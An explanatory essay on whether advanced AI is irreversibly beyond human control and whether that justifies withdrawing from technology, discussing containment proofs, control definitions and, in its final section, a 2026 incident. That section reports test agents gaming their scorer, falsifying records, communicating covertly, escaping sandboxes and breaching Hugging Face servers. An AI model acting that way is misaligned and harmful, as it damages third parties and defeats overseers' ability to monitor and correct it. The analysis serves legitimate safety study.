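# Whether advanced AI is already beyond human control for good, and whether that is a reason to withdraw from technology

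## What the claim says, and what control and irreversibility mean

Some people believe that artificial intelligence (AI) has passed a point after which humans cannot regain control. Some of them conclude that the right response is to give up advanced technology, alone or in a community of like-minded people. People held similar views about earlier technology before computers existed. A person could accept the belief about AI without the conclusion about how to live, or the reverse.

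In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist, had signed it "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and developing far faster than any animal. He wrote that people were breeding their own successors because they kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves and act on their own. He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would still need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation.

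Butler ended by calling on his readers to destroy every machine, without exception, and go back to "the primeval condition of the race". If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, the impossibility would prove that "the mischief is already done" and that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

That last step already contains much of the present dispute. Butler treats a fact about feasibility (people cannot give machines up) as a fact about power (machines are in charge). The first can be true without the second. A large city cannot do without sewers, for example, but the sewers do not govern it. The step also undermines his remedy, because calling for the destruction of machines is pointless if nobody can destroy them, and he gives no other advice in the letter for that case.

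Nine years later, Butler expanded on the letter in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a society that had taken its advice. The Erewhonians gave up machines centuries earlier, after a professor published a treatise against them. The professor is more careful than Cellarius. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and wants to check the change "while we can still check it". He concedes that people could not destroy every machine, because without tools or the knowledge of how to make them, humans would be extinct in six weeks. Even the sudden loss of steam power would bring anarchy, since steam had allowed the population to grow beyond what the country could feed without it. He therefore asks people to destroy only the inventions of the last three hundred years. After a long dispute about a mangle popular with washerwomen, the Erewhonians settled on 271 years.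 They also made further invention a crime as serious as having typhus, since they punish illness.

Getting rid of the machines took a civil war that reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists won with the help of new weapons they invented during the fighting. They then wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineering treatises, but generations later antiquaries still worked out what the machines had been for.

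Butler gives the professor one serious opponent, who holds that a machine is merely a spare limb. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On that view, humans cannot lose anything to machines, because machines are not a separate party. The reply is convincing for spades but less so for a machine that picks its own steps towards a goal, and people still dispute whether AI systems are more like limbs or more like parties with ends of their own. It is hard to tell how far Butler meant any of this. In his prefaces he denied that he was mocking Darwin and recalled following the letter with a second article that looked at machines from a different point of view.

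### The terms in use today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers turn such models into AI agents by connecting them to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting them take many steps towards a goal with little human input. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can copy, run and alter it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. It could take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning ability far above the human level, faster than people could respond. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and humans cannot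 stop them.

### Being in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Someone who plays the lottery honestly, for example, does not control whether they win. The outcome must also not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. What counts as plausible changes over time. A moon landing was out of reach for almost all of history but within reach by the middle of the twentieth century.

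Most definitions in the field start from the AI system instead, and say humans have lost control when they can no longer constrain what it does. Chin and colleagues consider this an essential part of the issue, but they worry that writers move from losing control of an AI system to losing the ability to steer the world, often without showing how one leads to the other. An agent could run outside human control on a rented server for a month while harvests, courts and elections carried on as before. People can also lose control of something they care about without any AI system gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that fail because they receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle.

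On this account, being in control has four requirements. They apply to any party that can set goals, whether a person, a company, a country or humanity as a whole.

The party must be able to set goals, and to drop or replace them when they fail. For example, a job-seeker who gets no offers must be able to apply elsewhere, or to give up and take early retirement.

The party also needs a working control loop, which means it can sense its surroundings, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again, including the effects of its intervention. To decide well, it needs a reasonable model of whatever it is trying to influence.

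Control also requires what the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety, enough capacity to counter the disturbances that the environment produces. A heating system that copes with mild weather but fails in a blizzard lacks it, and so does one that reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Only what it will do counts towards control, so an off switch that no government would dare to press adds none.

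Finally, if the party works through subsystems, their goals must align sufficiently with its own. A delivery company cannot keep to its schedule if its drivers do not care about arriving on time. It does not matter to the company whether they are also learning the guitar, because that goal does not affect the company's.

The last two requirements conflict. Rules that keep subordinates under control usually also limit what they can do, so a company that dictates everything its staff do may find that they cannot handle a surprise. Anyone who uses an AI agent faces the same trade-off, because tight permissions make the agent safer but less useful.

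AI can damage control at any of these points without being superintelligent. Recommender systems can draw people towards goals they would not have chosen. Automated selection of what people read online distorts what they sense. Long reliance on AI assistance can erode the skills people would need to act without it. An Air Canada chatbot granted customers discounts against company policy, a small example of a subsystem acting against its owner's aims. Chin and colleagues conclude that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time.

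This account makes it easy, probably too easy, to argue that control has already gone. If every overwhelmed court counts as a loss of control, then losses of control are ordinary, and societies often recover from them. The account also implies that nobody ever has complete control, because no goal is certain, no control loop is free of failures, no system can meet every disturbance, and anyone who works through others hands them some power. So the lack of full control over AI does not distinguish it from a delivery firm.

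In this account, control also comes in levels. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without steering each sheep, and the delivery company gets its parcels delivered without deciding when a driver changes lanes. Chin and colleagues express control as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. A party controls a goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. It can control one goal and not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. A statement that humans have lost control is therefore incomplete unless the goal is specified.

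Control also depends on whose control is meant. When a company releases a model over the public's objections, the company controls the release and the objectors do not. Some of the despair about AI may come from this difference in position. A person with no seat on a laboratory's board and no access to a minister is right to think that she does not control the development of AI, but it does not follow that governments cannot control it or that humanity has lost the means to do so. The difference also helps explain why withdrawal appeals to people, because someone with no influence over national policy may still be able to set and reach goals within a household.

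Some critics reject talk of control altogether. One objection is that humans never controlled AI or society and so have no control to lose. A related view from social theory is that nobody can command a complex social system from outside, only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues answer that the recommended alternative, watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they mean by control. They add that without the word, one could no longer tell people who can steer a situation from people who cannot. That answer seems right, and the claim under examination needs this distinction as much as its critics do, because saying that control has gone for good implies that someone once had it.

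### Losing control, and losing it for good

In the narrower sense common in policy, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Chin and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a definition of this kind. How bad a loss of control is and how long it lasts are separate questions. In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed judging them separately, as severity and persistence.

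The severity of a loss of control is independent of its persistence. An agent that wipes a hospital's records and then halts does severe damage, but the loss of control lasts only minutes. A self-copying program that nobody can remove, but that only wastes electricity, is persistent and mild. Someone who thinks that AI is beyond control for good is claiming that the loss of control is permanent. It would also have to be severe to be a reason to withdraw from technology.

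A loss of control is irreversible only when no realistic route to recovery remains. A loss that has lasted a long time may still be recoverable. The point of no return is the moment after which no available human action could restore control, whether or not anyone notices it. It can come well before the harm, as when a car is still on the road but braking can no longer keep it there.

Much depends on the word "available". The Erewhonians did get rid of their machines, though it took a civil war, so their position was terrible but not irreversible. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) uses "irreversible" more loosely, for decisions with a large expected cost of reversal, such as using military force or releasing self-propagating code. That category is sensible for deciding which actions an AI system should never take alone. It is too weak for the claim that control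 has gone for good, because people could still regain control even if nobody wanted to accept the losses involved.

Shu and Wei also give a formula for how small risks accumulate. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A 1% risk taken a hundred times comes to about 63%. People who think that loss of control is only a matter of time rely on this kind of reasoning. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on p staying above some floor, which Shu and Wei assume. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each action, the total never reaches 2%.

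*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three irreversible outcomes. The first is extinction. The second is a collapse that humans survive but after which they can never restore a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it, though people may remain alive and prosperous. Handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

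Their study is conceptual and does not estimate how likely any of this is. It is useful here mainly for the rule that each step toward a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. The steps are an initial failure, its spread, the failure of whatever should have stopped it, and the loss of every way to reverse it. A well-documented case of an AI system evading its safeguards is evidence about an early step, but it does not show that the failure can no longer be reversed.

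For the last step Sienicki and Sienicki use a conditional measure. Irreversibility is one minus the probability of recovery, given that a catastrophe has happened:

I = 1 − P(recovery | catastrophe)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 5%, and that people would eventually recover from 80% of such catastrophes. Then I is 0.2, and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. Reading the 0.2 as a 20% chance of permanent loss would overstate the danger twentyfold, because the 0.2 applies only if a catastrophe happens.

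They add that a failure to recover by a given date does not prove that the loss is permanent. The same example shows why. Suppose the catastrophe has happened, and that half of the eventual recoveries come within ten years, half of the remainder in the next ten, and so on. If ten years pass without recovery, the permanent cases make up 20% of the original total and the cases that will recover later make up 40%, so the probability that this loss is permanent has risen to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. After twenty years it is one half, and after thirty it is two thirds. It keeps rising but never reaches certainty. After only three months, it has risen from 20% to about 20.3%.

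Capable AI agents have existed for a few years at most. If people have lost control of them, they have had very little time to regain it, so their failure so far is weak evidence that they can't. Anyone who says control is lost "for good" has to identify something that prevents people from regaining it.

### Five theses

People who say that AI is already beyond control may mean any of five things, and often mean several at once.

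1. Control is impossible in principle. Nobody could reliably control a system far more intelligent than its controllers, because they would lack the variety to meet what it does. This is a thesis about a kind of system, and it could be true on a day when no such system exists. To get from it to "already", one has to add that somebody has built one, or that nobody can now prevent it.

2. Some systems have already escaped. This is a thesis about events, and its supporters can cite cases such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An escape shows that a safeguard failed. Whether the developer could find and stop the system afterwards is a further question, and the answer decides whether anything permanent took place.

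3. Released models cannot be recalled. Once an open-weight model is on machines that its developer cannot locate, the developer has no way to delete every copy. Of the five, this has the best title to the word "irreversible". Its object is narrow, though. What has gone is the power to withdraw a particular model with particular abilities, and people may still be able to defend the goals that they care about against whatever others do with it.

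4. Development cannot be stopped in time. Here the obstacle is human: companies and governments that compete with one another and cannot agree to halt. "Cannot" may shade into "will not", and the two support different conclusions, since people who will not stop today may change their minds after a bad enough accident. "In time" also implies a deadline that still lies ahead. A supporter can reply with the late-braking driver: the last chance to stop may have gone although the crash has yet to happen.

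5. Society depends on AI too much to turn it off. This is Butler's fallback, and the professor in *Erewhon* has a line for it, that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It requires no escape and no hostile machine. Its modern form is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. What it puts in doubt is whether people would use the power that they formally keep.

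None of these theses implies another. Every open-weight model could be impossible to recall even if people used them only for harmless work, and a society could depend completely on AI systems that do exactly as they are told. The theses can reinforce one another, however. A model that nobody can recall is more worrying if whoever holds it can also make it more capable, and an escaped agent is harder to shut down if hospitals run on the same servers. But anyone who argues from a combination of theses has to show that they are true of the same systems at the same time. People often offer evidence for one thesis, usually the one about escape, and then draw a conclusion that only another would support.

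### The missing premise

Even if one of the five, or all of them, established that control has gone for good, no advice would follow yet. People might give up technology in at least three ways. Relinquishment is a decision by a whole society, or by all societies, to give up a technology. Withdrawal is a decision by a person or a community to stop using, or live apart from, technology that everyone else keeps. A refuge is a place prepared so that some people survive a catastrophe elsewhere. The Erewhonians chose relinquishment. Most people who now draw practical conclusions from the loss of control have withdrawal in mind, sometimes with a refuge.

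The argument for withdrawal also depends on the premise that, if control has been lost for good, a person or community does better by withdrawing than by doing anything else. Withdrawal might be better because it protects people from harm, preserves skills and ways of living that would otherwise disappear, or weakens AI companies by depriving them of customers. People might also withdraw as a matter of conscience, because they refuse to take part in something wrong. The premise is then a moral one, and the results matter less.

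The five theses do not supply this premise, and the most extreme version of the claim counts against it. If AI systems decide what happens everywhere, a household in a valley without electricity has no more control than one in a city. Withdrawal could achieve more if the loss of control were milder. People who fear that society relies too heavily on AI could benefit from learning to manage without it, but that benefit does not depend on the reliance being permanent.

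The Erewhonians are a poor guide to what would happen if a family gave up AI today. They lived behind a mountain range that outsiders hardly ever crossed, and once the anti-machinists had won, nobody in the country still had the machines. The family's neighbours, employers, banks and government would all go on using AI.

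## The argument that no superintelligent AI can be controlled

According to the thesis that control is impossible in principle, a superintelligent system would be beyond human control however carefully people built it. Its best-known support comes from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

A computer program either finishes or runs forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that keeps adding one to a positive number until it turns negative runs forever. For some programs, nobody knows which will happen. One example is a short program that checks the even numbers from four upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since the eighteenth century, but have neither found one nor proved that none exists. Running the program would not settle the question, because a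 program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

Turing asked whether a general method could determine, for any program and its input, whether the program will stop, always answering correctly and within a finite time. He proved that no such method can exist. Suppose somebody had written such a checker, called Halt. Anyone could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary runs Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary then loops forever if Halt answers that the program would stop, and stops at once if Halt answers that it would run forever.

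When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Halt outputs "stops" and stops if Halt outputs "runs forever". Halt is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning no single procedure gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. Many individual cases, such as the countdown, are still easy.

### From halting to harm

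Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to AI. They treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs one procedure, Harm(R, D), to determine whether running R on D would harm humans, and another, Control(R, D), to disable the program if it would and allow it to run if it would not.

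The proof that Harm cannot exist goes as follows.

1. Suppose that Harm exists and gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. The aim is to find out whether T halts on I.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm with two instructions. It runs T on I, and then it runs HarmHumans, a procedure that is certain to harm people and takes a finite time.
4. Running T harms nobody, because T is a calculation cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it gets to its second instruction, and it gets there only if T halts.
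5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T halts. If the answer is no, T runs forever.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm does not exist.

To extend this from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and has at least one harmful action available. It follows that no single algorithm can decide every case of containment. The Max Planck Society, one of whose centres took part in the research, announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

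The headline goes further than the proof, which does not cover machines that resist their controllers. In the proof, Control can always disable the program, and T runs in perfect isolation. People lack only a way to know, in every case, when to use the off switch. A cautious strategy that disabled every program it could not prove harmless would never let a harmful one through. It would fail the definition of containment only because it would also stop some harmless programs.

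Alfonseca and colleagues' practical conclusion is also milder. They write that people would, at best, have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. If the rate were one in a billion, the chance of an error in a million decisions would be about 0.1%. But the theorem gives no method for getting the rate that low, and a superintelligent system might search for the errors instead of encountering them by chance.

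### A program that people can check

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which traces the core of the argument to a 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. But engineers only need to judge the program they are about to run, and some programs are predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

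A slightly larger example shows how far this goes. Suppose that a program controls the heater in a greenhouse, and that more than 10 kilowatts would start a fire. The program has three lines:

1. Run T for at most a million steps and call the number it returns x. If it has returned no number by then, set x to 0.
2. If x is below 0, set it to 0. If x is above 10, set it to 10.
3. Send x to the heater.

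T can be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands or a program that would otherwise run forever. Line 1 always ends because of the step limit, and after line 2, x is between 0 and 10, so the heater never receives more than 10 kilowatts. This proof holds for every T and every input, even though nobody can say in general what T will do. It requires that T can only return a number and cannot alter the other two lines.

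Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose the same design for AI in general. A "judge" function inspects each output, and if an output fails, the system substitutes a safe default. They recommend building AI from parts with proven properties instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards. They also point out that a single pass through a neural network always halts, because it is a fixed amount of arithmetic. One could in principle test the network on every possible input, but an input of 100 characters, at eight bits each, allows 2^800 possibilities, a 241-digit number that is far too large for this to be practical.

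The greenhouse proof is easy because its rule, "no more than 10 kilowatts", is easy to state. It is harder to define "no harm to humans", and Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge function. Even the heater program could stay within its limit and still kill every plant by sending zero all winter. AI agents add another problem because they run a model repeatedly, and a series of outputs can do damage even if each one passes inspection. The loop may also never end, so Melo and colleagues would cap the number of steps, which makes the system easier to analyse but limits what it can do.

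CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs, since developers could design it not to. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2021, because developers routinely give agents a command line, where the agents write and run their own programs. Developers could remove the command line, but that would make the agents less useful.

### Today's neural networks

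People who defend the impossibility thesis can reply that proofs about well-designed programs are irrelevant because nobody designs frontier models that way. Developers train these models by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read from the numbers what a model will do in a new situation. Alfonseca and colleagues add that formal verification has worked for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the world.

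Alfonseca and colleagues compare the task to finding "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all those with the same number of internal states. Recognising busy beavers is undecidable in general. When the paper was written, about 40 machines with only five states remained unresolved, and an AI system is vastly more complicated. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, which shows that particular cases can be solved despite the general undecidability, but it took decades of work even for machines this small.

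This reply is convincing about present methods. CSER agrees that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk. But the thesis has changed to one about how companies choose to build AI and how hard the results are to check, and no theorem determines either.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

The most developed version of the mathematical argument deals with systems that change their own code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that exhaustive search can in principle check one fixed system on finite hardware, though this may take impossibly long (chess is also finite, but has about 10^44 positions). His concern is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, might modify itself the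 day after its inspection.

He proves, under certain conditions, that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a safety property will survive the next modification. The proof treats a successor being as safe as the current system as a property of a program, so that Rice's theorem applies to it. He argues that using a second AI as supervisor does not help, because an AI able to check everything a general AI might do would itself be a general AI. It would need its own supervisor, and so on, with nobody checking the one at the top. Testing is also insufficient, because any test covers a finite number of situations, and one can always construct a system that behaves well in those situations and badly everywhere else.

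Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The greenhouse suggests that this is too strong. Let T rewrite itself every night, as long as it cannot touch lines 2 and 3. The system never stops changing, and the limit on the heater holds forever. His answer would be that T has given up some generality, because there is a part of the system that it may not alter. That is fair, and his list of such sacrifices is the most useful part of the paper for anyone building AI:

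| Safeguard | What the system gives up |
|---|---|
| A rigid monitor around the AI | Actions that the monitor's language cannot express |
| A proof of safety before each action | Safe actions whose proofs are too long |
| A short planning horizon | Foresight about long-term consequences |
| Isolation from networks and equipment | Most of its influence on the world |

Companies may refuse to accept these trade-offs, but the trade-offs do not make control impossible. Gumbau Mezquita writes that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. The badly behaved system that passes every test is a mathematical construction, and whether training produces anything like it is an empirical question.

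### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collects arguments from several fields for the view that humans cannot fully control advanced AI in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His slides for Kentucky legislators, *Future with AI* (2023), list some of the tools that control would require: explainability, comprehensibility, predictability, verifiability and unambiguous communication.

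He thinks all of them fail for a superintelligent system. A complete explanation of how it reached a decision would be too long for a person to follow, and a short one would leave things out. A person would have to be as clever as the system to predict each of its moves. Any verifier would itself need to be verified. Because human language is ambiguous, a system can carry out an order in a way that nobody meant.

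An earlier version of the paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), describes four types of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for him. With each step, the passenger has less say but more protection from his own careless orders. Yampolskiy argues that no point on this range offers both safety and control.

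He also offers the paradox that a perfectly obedient AI, if ordered to disobey, fails whatever it does. This proves that no system can follow every order that can be put into words, but the same is true of soldiers, and armies still function.

The argument depends heavily on the meaning of "fully". Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. The shepherd and the delivery company manage without that kind of control. A player who loses to a chess program cannot predict its moves, but can predict that it will win and can close the laptop. If control means reliably achieving attainable goals, unpredictable moves matter only if they put those goals at risk. Yampolskiy accepts that some AI systems can be safer than others, and that people can fully control a program that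 plays tic-tac-toe.

A defender can answer that higher stakes call for a higher standard. People survive their mistakes with dogs, which can't plan around their owners, but they might not survive one serious mistake with a superintelligent system. This is a strong reason to want much better evidence that such a system can be controlled before building it, but it does not prove that the evidence is unobtainable.

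### Hunt's case against safety research

Tam Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used Yampolskiy's work to attack AI safety research. His opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, predicts that AGI will improve itself into superintelligence "essentially overnight". He argues that any safeguard will be probabilistic and that a mind that capable will find the smallest flaw. In his view, work on "safer AI" therefore encourages companies to continue in the false belief that somebody will have a solution in time. He calls for a global pause in frontier development.

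Hunt reports that Jan Leike, then in charge of safety at OpenAI, replied that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is whether a safeguard is good enough. Yampolskiy agreed with Hunt that only probabilistic solutions exist but thought them better than nothing, because safety work might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

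The argument depends mostly on which of these numbers is closer to the truth, and Yampolskiy's theoretical limits do not provide an estimate. If the true figures were 1% and 2%, safety research would be among the most valuable work in the world, though a pause would still be wise. Hunt's charge that the research gives companies an excuse could be true even if the research works. But a flawed safeguard is hopeless only if the system becomes superintelligent before anyone can respond. Hunt wondered whether this had already started, citing November 2023 reports about an OpenAI project called Q*. The models released since then have improved quickly, but over months and years rather than overnight.

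His remedy, a pause, also counts against the idea that humans have already lost control. If people can still decide not to build superintelligence, they have a means of control that doesn't require understanding how it would work. Whether competing companies and countries would agree to a pause is a separate problem. People can also limit what they connect a system to. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss such isolation, and object that a sealed machine is useless and that even a narrow channel lets it manipulate the people who talk to it. Both objections are about isolating a machine that has been built, so they don't apply to a decision not to build one.

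### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry, a researcher and philosopher, argues that even an AI with harmless goals would eventually kill everyone. Remmelt Ellen makes the same argument in posts that explain Landry's reasoning more accessibly. They call the theory substrate-needs convergence. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introductory series, applies the theory only to AI that forms a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem, which repairs and reproduces its own parts without people.

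Such an ecosystem would consist of many connected components, which would change as machines replaced hardware and learned new code. Components whose changes happened to help them last longer or spread would become more common, whether or not any part of the system had this as a goal. Machines also need different conditions from living things. People need oxygen, for instance, but it corrodes metal. Over a long period, selection would favour components that altered the environment to suit machines, until humans could not survive in it.

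Instrumental convergence, the better-known worry about AI goals, is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources. According to *The convergent dynamic we missed*, it comes from optimisation inside the system, while substrate-needs convergence comes from selection acting on the system from outside. Giving the AI better goals would therefore not be enough. Controllers would have to detect and correct the harmful side effects of all the components, and Landry and Ellen hold that no control system could track more than a small part of these effects. Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, calls long-term alignment from outside "strictly impossible".

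In the discussion under Ellen's post *The Control Problem*, a critic replied that the scenario is plausible but not logically necessary, since machines could, for example, use the rest of the solar system. Ellen answered that the critic was thinking of robots making plans, while the argument is about selection that nobody plans. Even if many machines left for space, others would stay behind. This answers the critic's example, but doesn't show that the scenario is necessary. Suppose a harmful component spreads at a rate s, and the rest of the system finds and removes it at a rate c. The component takes over only if s is greater than c. Control is impossible only if there is always some component for which s is greater, whatever the designers do. The human body faces a similar problem with cancer, and usually suppresses it for decades, though not forever. Finding out which rate would be greater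 in a machine ecosystem requires measurement and engineering.

The argument deserves more attention than it has had. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* takes no side, but reports that its author became less sceptical after working through the argument. The danger it identifies would remain even if people and machines had good intentions. If that danger is real, it is a good reason never to let machines become self-sufficient. They are nowhere near self-sufficient at present, because people still mine the metals, run the chip factories and repair the power lines.

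### What the argument says about timing

Undecidability applies to every general-purpose computer ever built. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People still open apps, and they control their phones well enough. The lack of such a proof therefore does not by itself mean that humans have lost control.

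Any difference must therefore come from what the machine can do, and the arguments all concern machines far more capable than any known to exist: a superintelligence, an AGI that can rewrite itself without restriction, or an ecosystem of machines that needs no people. Manuel Alfonseca told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the AI news site Synced, that people might never reach AGI, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise".

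Alfonseca and colleagues argue that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent. The theorem only rules out a test that is right about every possible machine, and the lack of such a test is not evidence that a superintelligent machine already exists undetected.

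## The argument from AI systems that have acted outside their limits

People also argue that control has gone because AI systems have already broken through limits their developers set. The best documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, and OpenAI did not find out until a week after it ended.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in, and an automated scorer marks the result. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no connection to the internet or to other agents. But the agents could all download software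 from a shared internal store.

Agents had already used this store to communicate, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents were using a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. In late June agents gained administrator rights over the store. An alarm went off on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents still did not know how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

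On 8 July agents found another way to leave notes. By then OpenAI had started launching tens of thousands of agents on a new round of tasks. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells to the public with more safeguards. Others ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Part of that training took place during the weeks when the earlier notes were in the store.

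Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. They analysed a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning agents write out as they work. Words such as "expect" and "want" describe that reasoning here, and do not imply that the agents are conscious. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

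The agents were trying to get passing scores. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible because the weakness they had to exploit did not let anyone in. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours they developed a cheat that let them work out any flag without breaking into anything. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the cheat would have worked.

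The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions and tamper with the scoring. This work led them to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer operated.

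The agents started with passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had made public by mistake. They then ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Dubach, a blogger who worked through Hugging Face's report, counts 17,613 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of more than two a minute.

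### How it ended

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's timeline. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

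On 19 July agents broke out again, this time inside OpenAI. In one test, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to gain administrator control over the cluster, the group of connected machines that ran the tests. This set off an alarm, and early on 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Staff also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack.

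OpenAI stopped the tests and cut the agents' routes to the internet. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on models in the research model's family and locked away the model files, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It later paused some of its training.

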